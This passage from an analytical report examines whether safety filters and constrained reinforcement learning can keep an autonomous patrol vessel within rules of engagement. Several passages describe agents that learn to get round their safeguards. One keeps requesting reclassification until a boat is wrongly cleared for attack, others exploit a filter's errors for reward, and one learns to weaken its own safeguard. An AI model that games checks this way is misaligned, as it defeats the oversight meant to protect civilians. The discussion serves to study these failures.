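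The other approach is to learn the model from data, which changes the kind of guarantee. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces each unknown probability with a range that very likely contains the true value, and computes a shield that is safe for the whole range. The agent is then safe during both training and use, but only "with high confidence". *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a result of this form for shields built from a fixed dataset:

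$$\Pr\bigl(Q^{*}(s,a)\ge 1-\theta\bigr)\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

Here *Q\** is the highest achievable probability of staying safe after taking action *a* in state *s*. With θ at 1% and δ at 5%, the designers can be 95% confident that an action the shield allows leaves the agent at least a 99% chance of staying safe, provided it acts well afterwards. This guarantee is useful, but much weaker than a guarantee that the agent will never become unsafe. It also applies to the environment that produced the data, so it may no longer hold if smugglers in the strait change their habits after the last voyage.

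A filter that checks only the near future can work without a model. According to Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, such filters typically check only one or a few steps ahead, so they would miss dangers that take longer to develop. Their method learns to estimate whether a whole sequence of actions will end safely. It made training considerably safer in simulated navigation tasks, but the estimate is learned and can be wrong.

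The theorem covers only rules that have been written as formulas, and a missing rule is harder to detect than a wrong model because the filter works perfectly without it. A flawless shield built on the earlier zone formula would still permit damage that spreads into the zone. Proportionality is a bigger gap because it has no accepted formula. A shield that enforces only the patrol vessel's three rules would allow an attack that obeys them even if it does excessive harm to civilians, so the commander who gives permission would have to judge proportionality.

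### When the sensors are wrong

Now suppose that the model, the rules and the rule check are all perfect, and that the sensors are very good. Whenever the agent would use force if the identification rule allowed it, the sensors wrongly clear a protected vessel in 1 of 1,000 decisions, independently each time. The chance of at least one violation in 1,000 such decisions is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 0.63.$$

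The filter makes no mistake in any of the 1,000 decisions, yet the agent will more likely than not attack a protected vessel. That chance would fall to 1% only if the sensors erred no more than about once in 100,000 decisions.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same haze or unusual type of fishing boat can cause sensor errors repeatedly. For a given average error rate, clustering makes a season without errors more likely, but it also means that a day with errors is more likely to include several wrongful attacks in a row. A commander who approves each use of force may catch some errors, but hardly any if the commander sees only the label "attacker".

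Learning can make this worse. If the agent may request a fresh classification of the same fishing boat ten times, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one result wrongly clears the boat for attack is about 1%, ten times the original error rate. An agent that earns reward for removing threats could learn to keep requesting. Designers can prevent this by making the filter take earlier results into account, but only if they anticipate the problem. More generally, an agent can earn more reward by finding an imperfect filter's errors, so the filter's error rate when the agent proposes force may be higher than the rate engineers measured on ordinary traffic.

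A stricter filter could allow force only if the observations rule out that the craft is protected. This would restore the guarantee, but a blurred shape almost never rules out a fishing boat, so the filter would in practice forbid force. If the designers instead accept a small probability that the craft is protected, they are using a threshold again, and the filter will occasionally allow a wrongful attack.

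Researchers mostly set this problem aside. Hamilton and colleagues assume in all their experiments that the agent observes the full state. Kushwaha and Biron list partial observability as one of the main obstacles to using barrier methods outside small problems.

Sensors can also fail in the situation that a safety system exists for. In December 2020 an American F-16 crashed in a Michigan forest at night, killing its pilot, who had become disoriented in cloud. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) explains that the aircraft's ground-proximity warning relied on a radar altimeter on its underside, which gives no usable readings at extreme pitch or bank angles. The investigators' reconstruction showed the aircraft outside the altimeter's working range from the start of the event until impact, so the pilot would have received no warning.

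### When holding fire breaks a rule

The theorem's fourth assumption is met under the patrol vessel's three original rules, but it can fail once the orders also require the vessel to protect merchant ships. If an unidentified craft attacks a merchant ship, the vessel breaks the duty to protect by holding fire and the identification rule by using force.

The conflict will often resolve itself, since opening fire is strong evidence that a craft is an attacker. It remains if several craft are close together and the sensors can't establish which one fired. Asking a commander does not help if the answer comes too late.

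A shield can treat such dilemmas like any other trap and act earlier to avoid them. For example, it could require the agent to ask for a decision while the craft are still some distance away. But whether the dilemma arises also depends on what the other side does. If an attacker can create it whatever the vessel does, a shield that works backwards from the dilemma will eventually list every state at sea as unsafe, and the only safe policy will be to keep the convoy in port.

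The filter therefore needs instructions for cases in which every action breaks a rule. Without them the software will still do something, so leaving them out is also a design choice. Heck and colleagues' shields fall back on the actions with the lowest probability of ever reaching a bad state, which is sensible if all violations are equally bad. If some rules matter more than others, the filter should first exclude actions that break a higher-ranking rule and then compare the rest.

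For the patrol vessel, this ranking would usually favour holding fire, because the identification rule implements the legal principle of distinction, while the duty to protect in this example comes only from orders. The filter should block force, alert the crew immediately and record that the agent has broken its duty to protect. The crew may know something the sensors don't, and the agent's rules do not limit the crew's right to defend themselves.

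Holding is then a violation too, though the less serious one, so the theorem can't guarantee that the agent never breaks a rule. It can still guarantee that the agent never breaks the rules that holding always satisfies.

### Agents that depend on their filters

A filter also affects what the agent behind it learns. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents to keep a pendulum upright or to dock a spacecraft under speed limits, some with run-time assurance and some without. They then tested the finished agents with the filter on and with it off. These are the results for agents that trained behind a backup-controller filter with the PPO algorithm, averaged over ten random seeds:

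| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success, filter on | Success, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In two-dimensional docking without a penalty, success fell from 92% to 34% and the average score from 2.02 to −22.39 when the filter was off. Only the deductions for exceeding the speed limit are large enough to explain such a drop in score, so these agents had not learned to respect the limit. The filter had corrected every unsafe command during training, and nothing in the reward had discouraged the agents from issuing such commands.

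Deducting 0.001 points for each intervention, when docking earned one point, helped in the three-dimensional docking task but only partly in the two-dimensional one. Success rates also varied widely between agents, and Hamilton and colleagues conclude that the random seed used to start training partly determines how much an agent depends on the filter. They recommend penalising interventions if training has to be safe, but the agents that performed well most consistently had trained without a filter and lost points for breaking limits.

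For the patrol vessel, this suggests two stages of training. In a simulator, where a violation hurts nobody, the agent can train without the filter and be penalized for its violations. At sea, the filter has to stay on, so any learning there happens under the same conditions that made agents depend on the filter. The crew would not notice this dependence while the filter works. If the filter then failed, or a software fault disabled it, the agent might behave worse than it did when the vessel left port.

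*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a compatible result for agents that controlled simulated machines and also chose how long to wait between commands. Agents with run-time assurance needed 1.27 to 1.84 times fewer control steps than agents without it, and the reward alone could not replace the filter. In one variant with a fixed waiting time, the filter intervened on 80.6% of the steps in the pendulum task. The backup controller is mostly responsible for the safety record of such a system, so evaluating the agent requires the intervention rate as well as the violation rate.

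### The F-16's ground-collision avoidance

The best-known filter of this type in military service is the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force has used since 2014. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it. This is run-time assurance with a human pilot in place of the learned policy. Like the theorem's filter, it works without information about what the pilot intends.

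Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground used to be the main cause of death among F-16 pilots. Fabara (2012) counts 34 such accidents in the US Air Force between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. Engineers had tried six warning systems, but the accident rate per flight hour had not changed, according to Amy Burns, a programme manager at the Air Force Research Laboratory quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and the systems often warned so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off.

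Auto GCAS waits until the last moment for this reason. Air Combat Command lists its requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The system must not endanger the aircraft or pilot to avoid the ground, and it must leave the pilot free to fly low and in close formation. The designers ranked preventing collisions last, although it is the system's purpose, and so decided in advance what should happen when the requirements conflict.

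Before the system entered service, a test team flew 141 hours and made about 1,600 automatic recoveries, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The head of the company's Israeli division repeated these totals in December 2026 when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

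This is strong evidence that a filter can save lives in service, since at least some of the pilots were unconscious and could not have recovered on their own. But a count of saves omits the crashes the system failed to prevent, so it gives no failure rate. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. A filter that stopped 98% of unlawful attacks would be well worth having, but it would not guarantee compliance.

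Avoiding terrain is also a far easier problem than using force lawfully. The rule only compares the aircraft's altitude with the height of the ground. The ground is mapped and doesn't move, and the aircraft's path over the next few seconds is highly predictable. The fallback is also less risky, because an unnecessary pull-up usually interrupts a manoeuvre for only a few seconds, while an unnecessary decision to hold fire may lead to the deaths of a merchant crew.

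Even so, the system relies on GPS to locate the aircraft and on the terrain map, as the Air Force Research Laboratory explains, and GPS can fail. The aircraft that crashed in Michigan did not have Auto GCAS, but its GPS had also stopped tracking satellites, so nobody can be sure that Auto GCAS would have saved the pilot. In 2023 another F-16 crashed in South Korea after its combined GPS and inertial navigation system failed in bad weather, according to the Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash*.

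The problem is harder when the obstacle can move. The laboratory developed a second system that also avoids other aircraft and flight-tested it successfully in 2017, but could not put it into service because the aircraft lacked a suitable data link for exchanging their positions, speeds and altitudes. Those were friendly aircraft whose pilots wanted to be seen. The patrol vessel would need reliable information from strangers, but some have no transmitter, and an attacker could transmit a false identity.

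## How can an agent adapt without breaking rules as it learns?

A filter can keep a learning agent within rules written in advance, but it can't determine whether an action nobody has cleared would be harmless. An agent that must never break a rule can't try the action to find out, and better learning methods will not change this, so how much the agent can learn depends on what its designers already know.

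### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose an unfamiliar type of boat appears in the strait. In one possible world, all boats of this type belong to attackers, and force against them would be lawful. In another, they all belong to fishermen. The boats look and behave the same in both worlds, and only the use of force would reveal the difference. Until then, the agent's observations have the same probabilities in both worlds, and so do its choices:

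$$\Pr(\text{agent ever uses force}\mid\text{attackers})=\Pr(\text{agent ever uses force}\mid\text{fishermen}).$$

A hard constraint against attacking civilians requires the right-hand side to be zero, so the left-hand side must be zero too. The agent will therefore never use force against these boats, even if they all belong to attackers, and will never learn which world it is in. Choosing at random does not help, because even a one-in-a-thousand chance of using force would break the constraint if the boats belonged to fishermen.

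Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, model an agent that faces *T* situations. In each one, it either abstains, which scores 0, or follows a policy it learned earlier, which scores at most 1 but may do unlimited harm. Abstaining reveals nothing about what the policy would have done. Suppose every situation is far from anything in the agent's training, and the policy is equally likely to be good or disastrous there. An agent that never acts loses an average of half a point per situation compared with the best choice. An agent that acts even once risks a loss proportional to *T*. Either way, the expected loss grows in proportion to *T*, so longer experience never brings the agent's average performance close to the best possible.

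An agent can avoid breaking rules as it learns only if it has knowledge that does not come from its own trials. Liaw and Plaut find several kinds of such knowledge in earlier research. The agent may know the constraint exactly, as the patrol vessel's agent knows the coordinates of the protected zone. It may have a fallback action known to be safe, or a mentor to ask. Their own method assumes that similar situations have similar results, so the agent can act in fairly familiar situations and abstain in the rest. This prevents catastrophic errors but not small ones. In the strait, a coastguard inspection of one of the unfamiliar boats could resolve the uncertainty about them without any use of force.

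### A safe policy with room to spare

Many theorems assume that the agent starts with a policy that breaks the rules less often than the limit allows. The difference between the policy's violation rate and the limit, called slack, lets the agent try some new actions without exceeding the limit. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022), for example, assumes a known policy with known slack, because an agent that starts with no information cannot ensure zero violations while it explores.

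Suppose the safe policy has an expected cost of 0.02 per mission and the limit is 0.05. An untested policy could cost as much as 1, meaning a breach in every mission. If the agent uses the untested policy in a fraction α of its missions, it stays within the limit as long as

$$0.02\,(1-\alpha)+1\cdot\alpha\le 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha\le\frac{0.05-0.02}{1-0.02}\approx 0.03.$$

It can therefore try the new policy in about three missions out of 100. The rationed exploration in CONCORD followed a similar logic.

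The share can grow as evidence arrives. After 29 trials without a breach, the agent can be 95% confident that the new policy breaks a rule in fewer than 10% of missions, and may use it about 38% of the time. After 59 such trials the bound falls below 5%, and the agent may use the new policy in every mission. (An agent that recalculates after every trial needs a somewhat stricter formula.)

If the limit is zero and the safe policy has a cost of zero, the same calculation gives α ≤ 0, so the agent may not use the new policy at all. Waiting does not help, because an untried policy produces no evidence. Even 1,000 trials without a breach from another source, such as a simulator, would show with 95% confidence only that the breach rate is below 0.3%. A hard constraint leaves no slack, because no policy can have a breach rate below zero. Theorems that require slack therefore don't apply to the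 patrol vessel's three rules.

### What "zero violation" means in the theory

Some theorems guarantee zero or almost zero violation while the agent learns. "Violation" in these theorems usually means the amount by which the expected cost exceeds the limit. If the limit is 0.05, a patrol vessel that breaks a rule in one mission out of 20 has zero violation.

Older results also let a mission below the limit offset one above it. If the limit is 0.05 and the expected cost is 0.10 in one mission and 0 in the next, the average is 0.05, and the older measure records no violation. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) uses a stricter measure that adds up only the excesses, here 0.05. The guarantees for earlier algorithms of the same type allow this total to keep growing. One bound grows roughly as *T*^(6/7), where *T* is the number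 of missions, so ten times as many missions allow about seven times as much violation.

Zuo and colleagues prove that their algorithm, FlexDOME, keeps its total violation of the limit nearly constant however long it learns. It aims to stay below the real limit by a margin that is wide at first, when the agent's estimates are poor, and shrinks as data accumulate. The proof assumes that some policy stays strictly below the limit, although the agent need not know which one. In small simulated problems, the violation in each episode stayed near zero.

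*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses a similar margin. Its algorithm works with a limit slightly above the real one if small violations are acceptable, and slightly below it if they are not. When the real limit is zero, the algorithm can't use a lower one.

*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) sets a separate limit for every step, so staying well under the limit at one step can't make up for exceeding it at another. This is closer to how rules of engagement work, but the method still permits violations during exploration and bounds only their total size. Such a guarantee is useful for fuel consumption or delay, where a small excess does little damage, but it would not justify a small number of experimental attacks.

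### Safe sets that grow

An agent can sometimes expand its options without breaking a rule by starting with actions known to be safe and gradually trying others that differ only slightly. Suppose the patrol vessel must stay out of a closed area, but currents push it towards the area by an unknown distance. Oceanographers know that this drift increases by at most 100 metres for every kilometre the vessel moves closer.

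The vessel first passes at 2 km and measures a drift of 200 metres. The drift at 1 km can't exceed 300 metres, so a pass at that distance is safe too. There the vessel measures 220 metres, so the drift at 400 metres can't exceed 280 metres. It passes at 400 metres and measures 230 metres. At 200 metres the drift could reach 250 metres and carry the vessel into the area, so the agent goes no closer. It has cut its safety margin from 2 km to 400 metres, and each pass was known to be safe before the vessel made it.

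This works because each safe pass provides information about the next one. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) proves that safe learning is impossible without such a link. If nothing the agent observes while taking actions in its safe set can show that an action outside the set is safe, the set never grows. In every round, the agent then does worse than the best action that is actually safe, by at least a fixed amount. For example, the patrol vessel's agent could issue a thousand warnings without learning whether attacking an unfamiliar boat would kill civilians.

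*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, by Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), defines a safe move differently, as one from which the agent can return. In one of their simulated landscapes, an agent could move east to a rewarding area, but one of five possible heights for an unseen square would block the way back, so the move was safe with probability 0.8. An agent that required complete safety refused the move, while one that accepted some risk made it. In another landscape, the cautious agent first rejected a move, then saw more of the map and found that the move was safe. An agent can thus learn that an action is safe by observing more before it acts, without a risky trial. But the use of force can't meet this definition, because nobody can undo it.

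Prior knowledge can also overstate risk. In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an agent avoids any action whose expected risk, according to its current beliefs, exceeds a set maximum. An agent with highly accurate initial beliefs almost never entered unsafe states and learned near-optimal behaviour faster than any other version. But if the initial beliefs exaggerate the risk of the best action, the agent may never test it and so never correct the mistake.

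### Updating only on strong evidence

A more cautious approach is to keep the current policy until the data show, with high confidence, that a new version is better. Engineers use the data to calculate a lower bound on the new version's success rate, and install that version only if the bound exceeds the current policy's success rate.

For example, suppose the patrol vessel's current policy clears the way in 70% of encounters. A new version that succeeds in 17 of 20 trials has an estimated success rate of 85%, but the 95% lower bound is only about 66%, so the engineers keep the old version. If the new version succeeds in 85 of 100 trials, the bound rises to about 78% and they install it.

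Some of this evidence can come from old records. If the old policy warned in 20% of encounters of a certain kind and the new one would warn in 60%, engineers can give each recorded warning three times the weight. This method can improve how the agent uses warnings. But it provides no evidence about actions the old policy never took, such as a use of force that the rules have always prevented, because the records contain no examples of them.

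Even a 95% test will let through, on average, up to one of every 20 new versions that are slightly worse than the current policy. The method also assumes that future encounters will resemble the recorded ones. According to Tomashevskiy's *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026), Chandak and colleagues extended this kind of policy improvement to changing conditions in 2020. Tomashevskiy adjusts the constraints as well as the policy.

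### Constraints that follow the conditions

Tomashevskiy's system, LILAC+, estimates the current operating conditions, forecasts how they will change, and uses both to set three kinds of constraint. The first adjusts safety margins to the conditions, for example by requiring larger gaps in dense traffic. The second tightens those margins when conditions are changing faster than the agent has recently been able to adapt. The third spreads the remaining safety budget over the remaining steps. With a budget of 5 and 50 steps left, each step may use up to 0.1 of the budget, or less if the forecast is bad.

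The test task was to merge onto a simulated highway while traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise changed. An agent without constraints averaged 165.10 violations over the evaluation period and earned a reward of 177.56. Fixed constraints reduced violations to 4.76 and reward to 119.48, while LILAC+ reduced them to 1.55 and 109.70. LILAC+ therefore had about two thirds fewer violations than fixed constraints, with 8% less reward.

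These results probably overstate what the system could do at sea, because it read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator. The patrol vessel would have to infer another crew's aggressiveness from a radar track. Tomashevskiy claims the safety properties only when the estimates and forecasts are accurate and a safe action exists at every step.

A later system by the same researcher does infer the conditions from observations. In *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026), an agent watches the first moments of each episode and condenses them into a short numerical summary of the conditions. It predicts how this summary will change in later episodes and draws a region around each prediction, sized so that past forecasts would usually have fallen inside it. A filter then simulates manoeuvres and accepts one only if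 a pessimistic forecast of the distance to other vehicles stays safe throughout that region. If no manoeuvre passes, the agent brakes.

The main test was again a simulated highway merge, with two learning algorithms and three random seeds each. These are the averages when conditions had a 30% chance of changing between episodes:

| Version | Collision rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No safety constraints | 17.52% | 10.47 |
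| Fixed constraint | 6.72% | 9.89 |
| Constraint based on current conditions | 2.74% | 10.91 |
| Forecasts without calibrated regions | 2.03% | 10.51 |
| Full method | 0.21% | 11.73 |

Adapting the constraints made the agent safer and more successful than keeping them fixed, which is good evidence against freezing every safety margin. But the full method still had collisions, at rates from 0.12% to 0.95% across all the merging tests. It also assumes that conditions stay constant within an episode, so the tests did not cover a sudden change mid-episode.

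Both systems keep a fixed goal, such as avoiding collisions, and adjust the margins they use to achieve it. The patrol vessel's agent could adjust its margins too, for example by staying further from a closed area in strong currents, but it could not move the area's boundary.

### Blending a learned policy with a safe one

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, reached zero violations in simulation with a method that needs more prior knowledge. Their system, AutoSafe, combines a learned policy with a safe controller that engineers have derived from a model of the machine:

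$$a=(1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{learned}}+\lambda\,a_{\text{safe}}.$$

The weight λ is 0 well inside the safe region and rises to 1 at its edge, where the safe controller takes over completely. The blend also dampens exploration. When λ is 0.5, the variance from random changes in the learned action is only a quarter of its usual value.

When an ordinary filter replaces an action, the learner gets little information about how to improve, because many different bad proposals produce the same replacement. A gradual blend avoids this problem. In the tests, each system learned four simulated tasks with five random seeds. The table gives the average reward, then the average number of violations.

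| Task | AutoSafe | Switching filter | Lagrangian method | No constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 477.7; 0 | 384.5; 0 | 474.9; 99.2 | 478.6; 74.4 |
| Controlling blood glucose | −131.2; 0 | −124.0; 0 | −192.6; 23.6 | −155.0; 24.4 |
| Flying a quadrotor | 740.8; 0 | 17.5; 50.0 | 0.0; 262,756 | 0.6; 2,437 |
| Walking on uneven ground | 2,015; 0 | 1,881; 0.2 | 17.9; 17,825 | 601.5; 1,896 |

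AutoSafe also learned on a real cart and pole in three runs. A small computer on the machine ran the policy 50 times a second, while a remote workstation periodically sent it updated parameters. Over time, performance improved and the agent relied less on the safe controller. This is direct evidence that a physical machine can learn safely in operation, at least when engineers understand its mechanics as well as those of a cart and pole.

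The result doesn't apply to the use of force. AutoSafe needs actions it can average, so, like a barrier function, it suits steering but not a choice between holding fire and using force. Cao and colleagues also assume that the agent observes the true state, which it doesn't in the case of the blurred fishing boat.

AutoSafe learns from the reward how sharply λ, the safe controller's weight, rises near the edge. Halfway to the edge, this weight could be 38% with a gentle setting or 8% with a sharp one. When the task conflicted more with the safe controller, the agent learned sharper settings, which delayed the intervention. This was acceptable because a fixed trigger still gave the safe controller full control at the edge. Without such a trigger, an agent that adjusts its own caution would learn from the reward to weaken its safeguard.

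### Arkin's "guilt" value

In an early military proposal for adapting in the field, Arkin and colleagues designed an ethical adaptor to work alongside their governor. It keeps a number called "guilt", though they stress that the robot feels nothing. After each use of force, the adaptor compares the harm the robot predicted with the harm observed by the robot or people nearby. If the observed harm was worse, the number rises. At certain thresholds the adaptor disables weapons, starting with the most destructive, and at the maximum it disables them all. The robot may then continue only in roles such as reconnaissance.

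In a simulated demonstration, a robot predicted no civilian harm but killed two civilians and damaged a building. The adaptor added

$$0.75\times(2\times1+1\times50+1\times25)=57.75$$

points, out of a maximum of 100. The weight of 1 applies to each civilian death, and the weights of 50 and 25 to the degree by which deaths and damage exceeded the acceptable level. The factor of 0.75 reflects a mission of medium importance. After a second attack with unexpected civilian deaths, the value reached the maximum and the adaptor disabled every weapon.

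The designers chose all these numbers arbitrarily. The factor falls to 0.5 in a mission of high importance, so the same harm adds only 38.5 points, which is hard to defend. A more important mission may justify more expected harm, but it doesn't make the robot's predictions more reliable, so an unexpected death is equally good evidence of a faulty estimate whatever the mission's importance.

The value can only rise during a mission. It stays in force until people have reviewed the mission, unless an operator overrides it and accepts responsibility. Arkin and colleagues also designed, but had not built, a review process that could add new prohibitions after the mission.

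Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, allow no changes from learning during a mission except those the adaptor makes. Before the next mission, the system must explain any change in its constraints to the operator, who then decides whether to use it. They require this because an operator can't fairly be held responsible for a machine whose behaviour has become unpredictable. The adaptor changes what the robot will do if an identical situation arises later in the mission, but its designers have fixed every possible change in advance, so testers can examine each level of restriction before departure.

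Arkin (2009) calls the guilt mechanism a proof of concept in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, the project's final report to the US Army Research Office. Arkin later told Hyman, a journalist writing for *Communications of the ACM*, that he did not know whether the Department of Defense would use the architecture.

### Limits that can only tighten

Arkin's adaptor belongs to a wider class of designs in which the agent may remove actions from its permitted set during a mission but never add any. If *A* is the permitted set in state *s*, then

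$$A_{t+1}(s)\subseteq A_t(s)\quad\text{for every state } s.$$

Removing actions from the original set can't add a forbidden one, so the agent still complies with every prohibition that the original set satisfied. This holds even if the agent learns from false data or an opponent deliberately misleads it. The same guarantee does not cover duties. If the orders require the vessel to defend merchant ships, removing the actions it needs to defend them may cause a breach.

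Tightening can reduce some errors but not others. Raising the certainty threshold results in fewer wrongful attacks but more missed attackers, and it doesn't make the agent better at telling fishing boats from attackers. Tightening also can't prevent the first harmful mistake, because the adaptor reacts only after one has happened.

The main weakness is that mistaken restrictions accumulate. Suppose the agent has ten levels of restriction, and each encounter has a 1% chance of producing a false report that triggers the next level. After 1,000 encounters without a review, the agent will probably be at or near the last level, even if it has never done anything wrong. An opponent could speed this up by staging apparent civilian harm. People therefore need to review the restrictions regularly and lift those triggered by false reports.

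The agent can still learn a good deal within fixed limits. Holding, warning and asking the commander for permission never break the patrol vessel's three rules, so the agent can experiment with them freely and learn, for instance, when warning early saves time. But this learning can indirectly affect the use of force. If the commander wrongly approves one request in 1,000, an agent that learns to ask twice as often will cause about twice as many wrongful approvals. The designers should therefore limit or monitor how often it asks.

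### Learning at sea, in port or in a simulator

An agent can use experience from operations in three places, which differ in speed, risk and the opportunity for review:

| Where the agent learns | Speed | Risk | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| At sea, during a mission | Seconds to minutes | Trial and error affects real people | Only automatic checks before a change takes effect |
| In port, from mission records | Hours to weeks | The new version may fail at sea, but it has not experimented there | People can examine and reject the new version |
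| In a simulator corrected with mission records | Hours to weeks | Violations in training hurt nobody, but the simulator may be wrong | People can examine both the new version and the simulator |

Learning at sea is worth the risk only if the lesson would be out of date by the time the vessel reached port. This may be true of a damaged rudder or an unusual current, and AutoSafe shows that a machine can learn such things safely if it has a reliable backup. It is less likely to be true of judgements about who is an attacker. Those lessons depend on facts that may take days to establish, and a mistake can kill people.

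Updating agents between missions avoids unreviewed changes, but a faulty update can reach the whole fleet, while a false lesson learned at sea affects only one vessel. Installing the update on one vessel first would limit the damage but delay the update for the others.

In a simulator, the agent can try forbidden actions and learn from the results. Mission records can make the simulator more realistic, for example by showing that local boats are faster than its designers assumed. But the records contain no forbidden uses of force, so the designers have to assume how those would have turned out. If they assume that the unfamiliar boats in the strait belong to attackers, the agent will learn to propose force against them. Millions of simulated encounters will then make the policy look well tested without adding any evidence about who is on board.

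## Can feedback from operations be trusted?

A simulator can score an agent's decision about a fishing boat immediately and correctly, because the simulator placed the boat in the strait. At sea, somebody has to find out what happened before the agent can learn from its decision.

The patrol vessel's reward is easy to calculate because it depends on whether a merchant ship reaches port. Breaches of some rules should also be quick to detect. The vessel's log shows where a craft was and whether the commander had given permission, which is enough to check the zone and permission rules. But whether the vessel broke the identification rule depends on who was aboard a boat that may have sunk. The agent would therefore receive its rewards promptly and in full, while feedback on the most serious breaches might arrive months later or never.

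### Damage assessment as a source of rewards and costs

Armed forces estimate the results of an attack in a damage assessment, often from video taken from the air. In September 2015 the American-led coalition against Islamic State (ISIS) bombed two houses in Mosul and published a video describing them as a car-bomb factory. The houses were the homes of Basim Razzo and his brother, and the attack killed four members of the family. In *The Uncounted*, an investigation for The New York Times, Khan and Gopal (2017) report that the coalition's own assessment concluded within six weeks that the attack had probably killed civilians. But an "administrative oversight" kept the deaths out of the public count, and the coalition took 15 months to confirm that it had carried out the strike. An agent trained on the public record during that time would have learned to treat the attack as a success.

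Some findings take much longer. In 2025 US Africa Command concluded that a 2018 air strike in Somalia had killed a third civilian, a teenage boy, according to the *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* from the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself. In February 2026 the military was still assessing 15 reported incidents from its 2025 operations in Yemen.

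Assessments are also incomplete. The department accepted that three of its strikes in Yemen had killed civilians, but the units involved did not visit the sites or interview witnesses, because the area was contested. *In Search of Answers*, published by the Center for Civilians in Conflict, reviewed 228 American investigations from Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. The Intercept (2020) reports that investigators had inspected the site in only 16% of those cases. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022) concludes that civilian harm is inherently hard to detect in air campaigns, particularly when strikes hit buildings. A strike that sinks a boat leaves even less to inspect than one that hits a building.

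Even the record of a force's own actions can be wrong. A coalition officer told Khan and Gopal that the military had "100 percent accountability" of where its weapons landed. But a coalition video showed a direct hit on a water plant, and the nearest attack in the strike log was 600 metres away. An officer quoted in RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) knew from experience that data were missing, but not how much. Records can also contain clerical errors. The Department of War's table for one Yemen strike lists 68 people killed and 47 injured, while the text below it reverses the two numbers.

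Finally, the armed forces that carry out an attack also assess it and decide who counts as a civilian. American rules exclude anyone directly involved in an incident from assessing it, but the assessors still belong to the same armed forces. In 2025 the US military attacked boats in the Western Hemisphere whose crews it called narco-terrorists, and the command responsible reported no civilian casualties there. If a force classes everyone aboard such boats as a combatant, an agent trained on its records will receive no penalty for killing them, even if they were civilians.

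Mistakes against a force's own side come to light much faster. In 2009 Ray Ramos, an American platoon leader in Afghanistan, authorised fire on a position after snipers, machine gunners and intercepted enemy radio messages all indicated it was hostile. It was the wrong place, and two American soldiers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), the first sign of the error is a panicked radio call. Fishermen may have no way to radio the patrol vessel. An agent that learns from whatever feedback arrives will therefore get better at protecting its own side sooner than at protecting strangers.

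### Errors that reveal themselves and errors that don't

The agent also gets no feedback on actions it did not take. If it holds fire and the other craft leaves, nobody may learn whether that craft was a fishing boat or an attacker that changed course.

If the agent holds fire against a real attacker, the attack reveals the mistake within minutes. If it uses force against fishermen, the mistake may stay hidden. This difference makes force look better than it is. Suppose the designers count a wrongful attack as 99 times as bad as a missed attacker. The agent then does best by using force only when it is at least 99% certain. Now suppose that every missed attacker enters the records, but only one wrongful attack in ten does. A wrongful attack then carries an average weight of 9.9 instead of 99, and the best threshold according to the records is

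$$\frac{9.9}{1+9.9}\approx 0.91.$$

An agent that learned its threshold from these records would attack even when there was a 9% chance that the craft was harmless. A filter with a fixed threshold of 99% would prevent this. But the filter relies on a recognition model, and if engineers retrain that model on records that label dead fishermen as attackers, it will give similar boats a higher probability of being attackers.

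### How much civilian harm goes unrecorded

Khan and Gopal tried to measure the gap. They visited the sites of 103 air strikes, all those they could identify from the period of ISIS control in three areas of northern Iraq. They interviewed witnesses, searched the rubble for bomb fragments and compared satellite images. About one strike in five had killed a civilian. By the coalition's count, 89 of its more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq had done so, or one in 157. The rate Khan and Gopal found was 31 times the official one.

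The arithmetic is right, but the figure is less precise than it looks. Iraqi aircraft carried out some of the 103 strikes, and coalition analysts accepted only 30 as probably the coalition's. Six of those 30, again one in five, killed at least 21 civilians. If the 30 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 8% to 39%, or from 12 to 60 times the official rate. The comparison is also between three populated areas and the whole of Iraq, where some strikes presumably hit targets far from civilians. But the sample left out western Mosul, where the fighting may have killed the most civilians.

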